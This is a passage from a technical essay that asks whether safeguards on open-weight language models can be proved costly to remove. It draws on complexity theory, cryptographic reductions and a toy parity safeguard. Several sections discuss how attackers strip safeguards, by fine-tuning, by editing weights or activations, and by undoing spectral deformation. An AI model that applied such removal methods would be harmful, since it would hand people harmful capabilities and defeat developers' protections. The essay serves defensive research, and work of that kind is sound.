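Rosati and colleagues ruled out slowing an attacker by trapping the model in a bad local minimum, partly because such points are intractable to find. They cite Bubeck and Mikulincer (2020), who study the search for stationary points, where the slope is zero and gradient descent stops. In 2021 Fearnley and colleagues gave strong evidence that this search is hard in general by proving that, even for a function of two variables on a square, it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knew a fast method.

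The hardness result depends on how flat the point has to be. On a smooth function, gradient descent brings the slope below $\varepsilon$ in roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates, times a constant that depends on the function. Leaving out the constant, that is about 10,000 updates at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and about $2^{200}$ at $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$. The hardness result concerns precision like $2^{-100}$, which fine-tuning never needs. The main result of Bubeck and Mikulincer is a faster search method for functions of a few variables, so their paper is weak support for calling the problem intractable.

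These theorems would also hinder the defender rather than the attacker. An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests well and doesn't care whether the slope of the loss is exactly zero there. The defender does need a point where it is zero, and needs it for a particular model that must stay good at everything else. A defender could build such a point into the network instead of searching for one, as Goldwasser and colleagues did with redundant weights, but that stops only plain gradient descent.

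### Attackers who only take averages

The strongest unconditional bounds for learning apply to a restricted kind of learner, which Kearns defined in 1993. It learns through statistical queries rather than from individual examples. Each query asks for the average of some quantity over the data, and the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance $\tau$. Gradients are averages of this kind, and with a batch of 10,000 examples, their random error is about 0.01.

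Parity shows how such a bound works. Let each input be a list of $n$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the label be the product of the signs at $k$ secret positions. The number of possible secrets is

$$M = \binom{n}{k}$$

Write $\chi_T(x)$ for the product of the signs at the positions in $T$. Any query with values between $-1$ and $1$ splits into a part that ignores the label and a part $g(x)$ that multiplies it. If the secret is $T$, the second part contributes the average $c_T$ of $g(x)\chi_T(x)$. Products over different sets of positions are uncorrelated, which gives

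$$\sum_T c_T^2 \le 1$$

At most $1/\tau^2$ secrets can therefore have a $c_T$ larger than $\tau$ in size. For every other secret, an answer that ignores the label completely is within the tolerance. Each query thus rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ of the $M$ possibilities, and an attacker who makes $q$ queries finds a randomly chosen secret with a probability of at most about

$$\frac{q}{\tau^2 M}$$

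With 1,000 signs, six secret positions and a tolerance of 0.01, $M$ is $1.37 \times 10^{15}$ and the attacker needs about 137 billion queries. The bound has the form that concrete security requires, since an attacker who makes 1% of those queries has at most a 1% chance of success.

However, a gradient contains one average for every weight, so a single update of a 6.9-billion-parameter model uses 6.9 billion queries. The bound would therefore rule out success only within about the first 20 updates.

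The bound does not apply to an attacker who looks at individual examples. Replacing the signs with 0s and 1s turns each labelled example into a linear equation for the secret. Slightly more than 1,000 examples give enough equations to find the secret by Gaussian elimination, in about a billion simple steps. Gradient methods can also avoid the bound. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that gradient descent with small batches and precise enough arithmetic can imitate any efficient learning method, given a suitably designed network.

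Making a model's gradients noisy doesn't work as a defence, even though the bound implies that noisier gradients mean a larger $\tau$ and hence more queries. Rosati and colleagues reject the idea because Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that such noise is easy to defeat. An attacker can also avoid making queries about the data by editing the weights directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that edits to a model's internal activations have already broken leading unlearning methods. The extra layers that undo spectral deformation need no training data either.

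### Data built to be hard

Some hardness theorems apply to every efficient learning algorithm. In 1989 Kearns and Valiant built a learning problem from encryption. Each example is an encrypted number paired with the original number's last binary digit. Anyone can produce unlimited examples by encrypting numbers of their choice with the public key. An algorithm that learned to predict the last digit for new encrypted numbers could partly decrypt secret messages, so learning is as hard as breaking the cipher. Yet a fairly small circuit can compute these digits if it contains the secret key.

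Later work moved closer to real networks. Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that, if a certain lattice problem is hard, networks with two hidden layers can be hard to learn even when the inputs are drawn from a normal distribution and every label is correct. In both cases, though, the theorists chose the function to be learned so that it would look random to anyone without the key.

A reduction of this kind requires constructing training examples that encode the hard problem. Nobody can write virology papers that encode a cipher, and an attacker wouldn't train on them anyway. Harmful text is whatever people have written about a subject, and it has no mathematical definition, so a theorem can cover it only through assumptions that are difficult to check. These theorems also show that learning is infeasible, whereas a harmful subject can be learned at the from-scratch cost, $S$. A developer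 needs to prove that removing the safeguard costs nearly $S$, and can't prove that it costs more than $S$.

### A hundred billion bits of help

The learner in all of these theorems starts with nothing, whereas an attacker starts with the released weights, which are the result of an enormous computation. At 16 bits per weight, the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues give an attacker about 110 billion bits of what complexity theorists call advice.

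Cryptographers have studied advice in a much simpler setting. Suppose a random function has a trillion possible inputs, and someone wants to find one that produces a given output. Without advice, this takes about a trillion attempts. In 1980 Hellman showed that after one long preparation, a table of about 100 million entries cuts each later search to about 100 million steps. Yao proved in 1990 that the size of the table times the length of the search must be at least about a trillion, which leaves open whether a million of each could be enough. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan showed in 2019 that a sufficiently better lower bound would also settle open questions about the size of circuits, which helps explain why nobody had narrowed the gap in the 29 years since Yao's proof.

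A safeguard calls for something more delicate than Yao's theorem, which says that advice of a given size can help only so much with one task. Here the same advice must be nearly worthless for harmful tasks and very valuable for harmless ones. Suppose an attacker can extract some useful piece of knowledge from the weights at a cost of $x$, and that having this piece would save $s$ when training a harmful model from scratch. Then

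$$A \le S - s + x$$

The piece might be English grammar, the ability to follow a long argument or undergraduate chemistry. To prove that $A$ is close to $S$, a developer must show that, for every such piece, either $s$ is small or $x$ is nearly as large as $s$. But honest users download the model because they can use its grammar and chemistry with almost no compute.

### No floor under the baseline

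Nobody has proved a lower bound on $S$, the denominator of the removal ratio, for any useful ability. Even a perfect argument about the weights would therefore leave $S$ unknown.

Pure mathematics, as well as better training methods, could lower the known upper limit on $S$. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and the usual estimate of $6ND$ operations assumes the schoolbook method, which takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n \times n$ matrices. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI proved that the true exponent is exactly 9/4. For $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrices, $n^{9/4}$ is smaller than $n^3$ by a factor of 512. Training would not need 512 times fewer operations, because the exponent leaves out constant factors, which have made nearly all such methods useless in practice.

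The same paper proves that no method can do better than 9/4, which gives a lower bound for matrix multiplication, one of the main operations in training. Training itself still has no lower bound, because a different training method might need fewer or smaller multiplications, or might use something other than large matrix multiplication. Another OpenAI proof from that evening shows why a long-standing record is no substitute for a lower bound. From the 1960s until this autumn, the best known method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, took about $N \log N$ steps. The minimum is now known to be about $N\sqrt{\log N}$.

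### What the proofs of autumn 2026 changed

AI systems settled several famous questions about computation within a few weeks. The table lists their status in early December and two questions that remain open.

| Statement | Status | Relevance to safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Open | A proof would concern the worst case |
| One-way functions exist | Open | Most cryptographic reductions rely on it |
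| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP | Proved in November | Covers circuits that only add and multiply |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved in October | Worst-case hardness of approximation |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October | Theorems that assume it no longer guarantee anything |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | Proved in November | Limits one ingredient of training |

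Progress on lower bounds was remarkably fast. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, OpenAI listed a bound of order $n^4/\log n$ for the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of an $n \times n$ table. That bound covered formulas, which can't reuse intermediate results. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that even general circuits of additions and multiplications need more than any fixed power of $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's bound as

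$$e^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. If $c$ were 1, this would overtake $n^2$ only when $n$ passed about 3,000, and $n^3$ only when it passed 500 billion. A bound can be a historic achievement and still promise little at the sizes people use.

The weights of the 6.9-billion-parameter models fill about $1.1 \times 10^{11}$ bits. By the $6ND$ formula, pretraining took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly twice the square of the number of bits. A proof that removing the safeguard takes as many operations as retraining would therefore amount to a lower bound quadratic in the size of the input, which is the file of weights.

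Quadratic lower bounds on general computation are a weaker goal than P ≠ NP, but they have also been out of reach. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in June that there was no workable approach to P versus NP. He advised anyone attempting the problem to start by proving that satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that they would fail at that too.

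In 2022, the best lower bound on the size of general logic circuits for any explicit function was about 3.1 times the input length. For an input as long as the weights, that is $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ gates. If a gate counts as one operation, an H100 performs that many in under a thousandth of a second. OpenAI's matrix paper contains a bound that grows faster than the input length, for detecting whether a list has duplicates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) extends it to ordinary logic circuits with a computer-checked proof. Nobody has yet worked out how much faster than the input length the bound grows, and detecting duplicates is a very different problem from fine-tuning.

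Lower bounds are hard to prove partly because theorists have shown that whole styles of argument are inadequate. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives the classic example. If every computer could run the same extra subroutine in a single step, P would equal NP for one choice of subroutine but not for another. An argument that works equally well with any subroutine therefore can't settle whether P equals NP. A second barrier, natural proofs, rules out most of the arguments theorists had used to prove lower bounds for circuits. Aaronson expects that the November proofs get past it because they end in diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. After those results, Aaronson put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%, and wrote a day later that a proof no longer seemed far off.

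A proof of P ≠ NP would not give a developer a lower bound on $A$, because it would not show that any typical, useful problem is hard. Similarly, Basu and Sabin (2026) write in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that even if P ≠ NP, AI might find shortcuts for the specific problems used in encryption.

### Assumptions can fail

Since unconditional bounds are so weak, a proof about a safeguard would almost certainly rest on an unproved assumption. A popular one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts, and the hypothesis was that any method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with a method whose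 exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI announced a refutation at almost the same time.

When the hypothesis was refuted, every lower bound that assumed it lost its support. OpenAI's August announcement cites one that was only months old, a theorem by Saha, Xu and Ye that finding the two points furthest apart takes quadratic time under a stronger version of the hypothesis. The theorem remains correct, but because its premise is false, it does not establish a lower bound.

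The claimed refutation had no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or conditions, far more than any computer could store. A safeguard whose proof relied on the hypothesis would have lost that proof in October, but it would have remained just as hard to remove by any method that anyone could run.

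Several of the cryptographic results on hidden backdoors and hard-to-learn networks rely on the hardness of lattice problems. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that is in theory the fastest known attack on the lattice problems behind two American encryption standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long. Anthropic still describes the standards as among the strongest available, though it is somewhat less confident in them over the long run.

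In both cases the assumption about growth changed, but the computation needed at realistic sizes did not. A conditional proof for a safeguard would be more robust if it assumed a specific number of operations for a specific problem size, such as "no known method solves this instance in under $10^{22}$ operations", instead of a rate of growth.

### A toy safeguard with a proof

For simple enough tasks, a developer can prove that removing a safeguard takes as much computation as relearning the harmful task. Suppose again that each input is 1,000 random signs. The harmless task is to report the sign at one particular position, and the harmful task is to report the product of the signs at six secret positions. These six positions are random, independent of the harmless task, and not chosen by the developer. The developer trains only on harmless data and releases the resulting model.

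Costs here are numbers of statistical queries with a tolerance of 0.01. Training the harmless model takes at most 1,000 queries, one to test each position, so $P \le 1{,}000$. Anyone could learn another task of the same kind just as cheaply, which means the model stays trainable. By the earlier bound, learning the harmful task from scratch takes at least 137 billion queries per success, counting a final guess as a query. Rearranging $S \le P + A$ then gives

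$$\frac{A}{S} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P}{S} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1{,}000}{1.37 \times 10^{11}} \;\approx\; 0.99999999$$

The safeguard meets the from-scratch criterion almost perfectly, and the developer did nothing except leave the harmful data out.

This lower bound covers only attackers who take averages, and Gaussian elimination would break the safeguard within seconds. To cover other attackers, suppose that a random tenth of the labels in the harmful data are wrong. Elimination combines many equations, so the errors accumulate until the answer is useless. Finding the six positions is then an instance of sparse parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers already assume is hard.

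The reduction is short. Someone who wants to solve an instance of the problem trains the harmless model, hands it to the attacker along with the noisy examples, and gets back a harmful model. Flipping one sign at a time in that model's input shows which six positions matter. If $r$ is the small cost of this last step and the problem takes at least $t$ operations, then

$$A \ge t - P - r$$

The bound holds even if the attacker reads, edits or discards the weights. It has a complete conditional proof, which no safeguard for a language model has.

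The best known running time can fall even for sparse parity with noise. Valiant's 2012 algorithm solves the problem in about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of matrix multiplication. In 2024 the best known value of $\omega$ was about 2.37. With $\omega = 9/4$, the estimate for $n = 1{,}000$ signs and $k = 6$ positions falls from about $1000^{4.74}$ to $1000^{4.5}$, roughly a fivefold drop if constant factors stay the same. A developer who had set $t$ from the older estimate would have to lower $t$.

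### From the toy to a transformer

The ratio is high in the toy example, as it is for a spell-checker, because the released model took almost no work to produce compared with the harmful one. Suppose instead that the tasks overlap, and the harmless task is the product of five of the six secret positions. An attacker with the released model can read off those five and try each of the other 995 positions in turn, so $A$ is at most about 1,000 queries, plus the small amount of work needed to read the model.

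Without the model, the attacker first has to find the five positions, even with access to the harmless data. There are $8.25 \times 10^{12}$ possible sets, and each query rules out at most 10,000, so $S$ is at least 825 million queries. The removal ratio drops from nearly 1 to about 1 in 800,000. The harmful task is the same in both versions, and neither version of the model contains harmful data. The proof required the two tasks to be independent, which is never true for language models.

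Parity is also unusually favorable to the defender because an attacker who knows five of the six positions still predicts the label no better than chance, and so sees no sign of progress until they know all six. In most subjects, partial knowledge helps. A model that has learned half of virology answers more questions correctly than one that has learned a quarter, so each update of an attack can build on the one before.

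A construction by Rosati and colleagues brings the toy closer to the structure of a transformer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that a pretrained network computes from an input $x$, and let a final layer turn them into

$$Z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$$

The developer sets $W$ to zero and $b$ to a constant, so the output contains no information about the right answers, as in the one-weight example. But a small change $\Delta W$ still changes the output by $\Delta W\,\phi(x)$, whatever $W$ was before. The attacker can therefore change the output in the same directions as if the developer had removed nothing.

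In the parity toy with independent tasks, the features are 1,000 raw signs, and no weighted sum of them is correlated with a product of six. This makes the toy safe, and it takes one line to prove. In a transformer, the features come from pretraining on hundreds of billions of tokens, and developers value them because a short course of fine-tuning can adapt them to almost any subject. A lower bound for a transformer would require proving that these features are of little use for the harmful subject, even after any further training that takes little compute, but nobody has a mathematical description of either the features or the subject.
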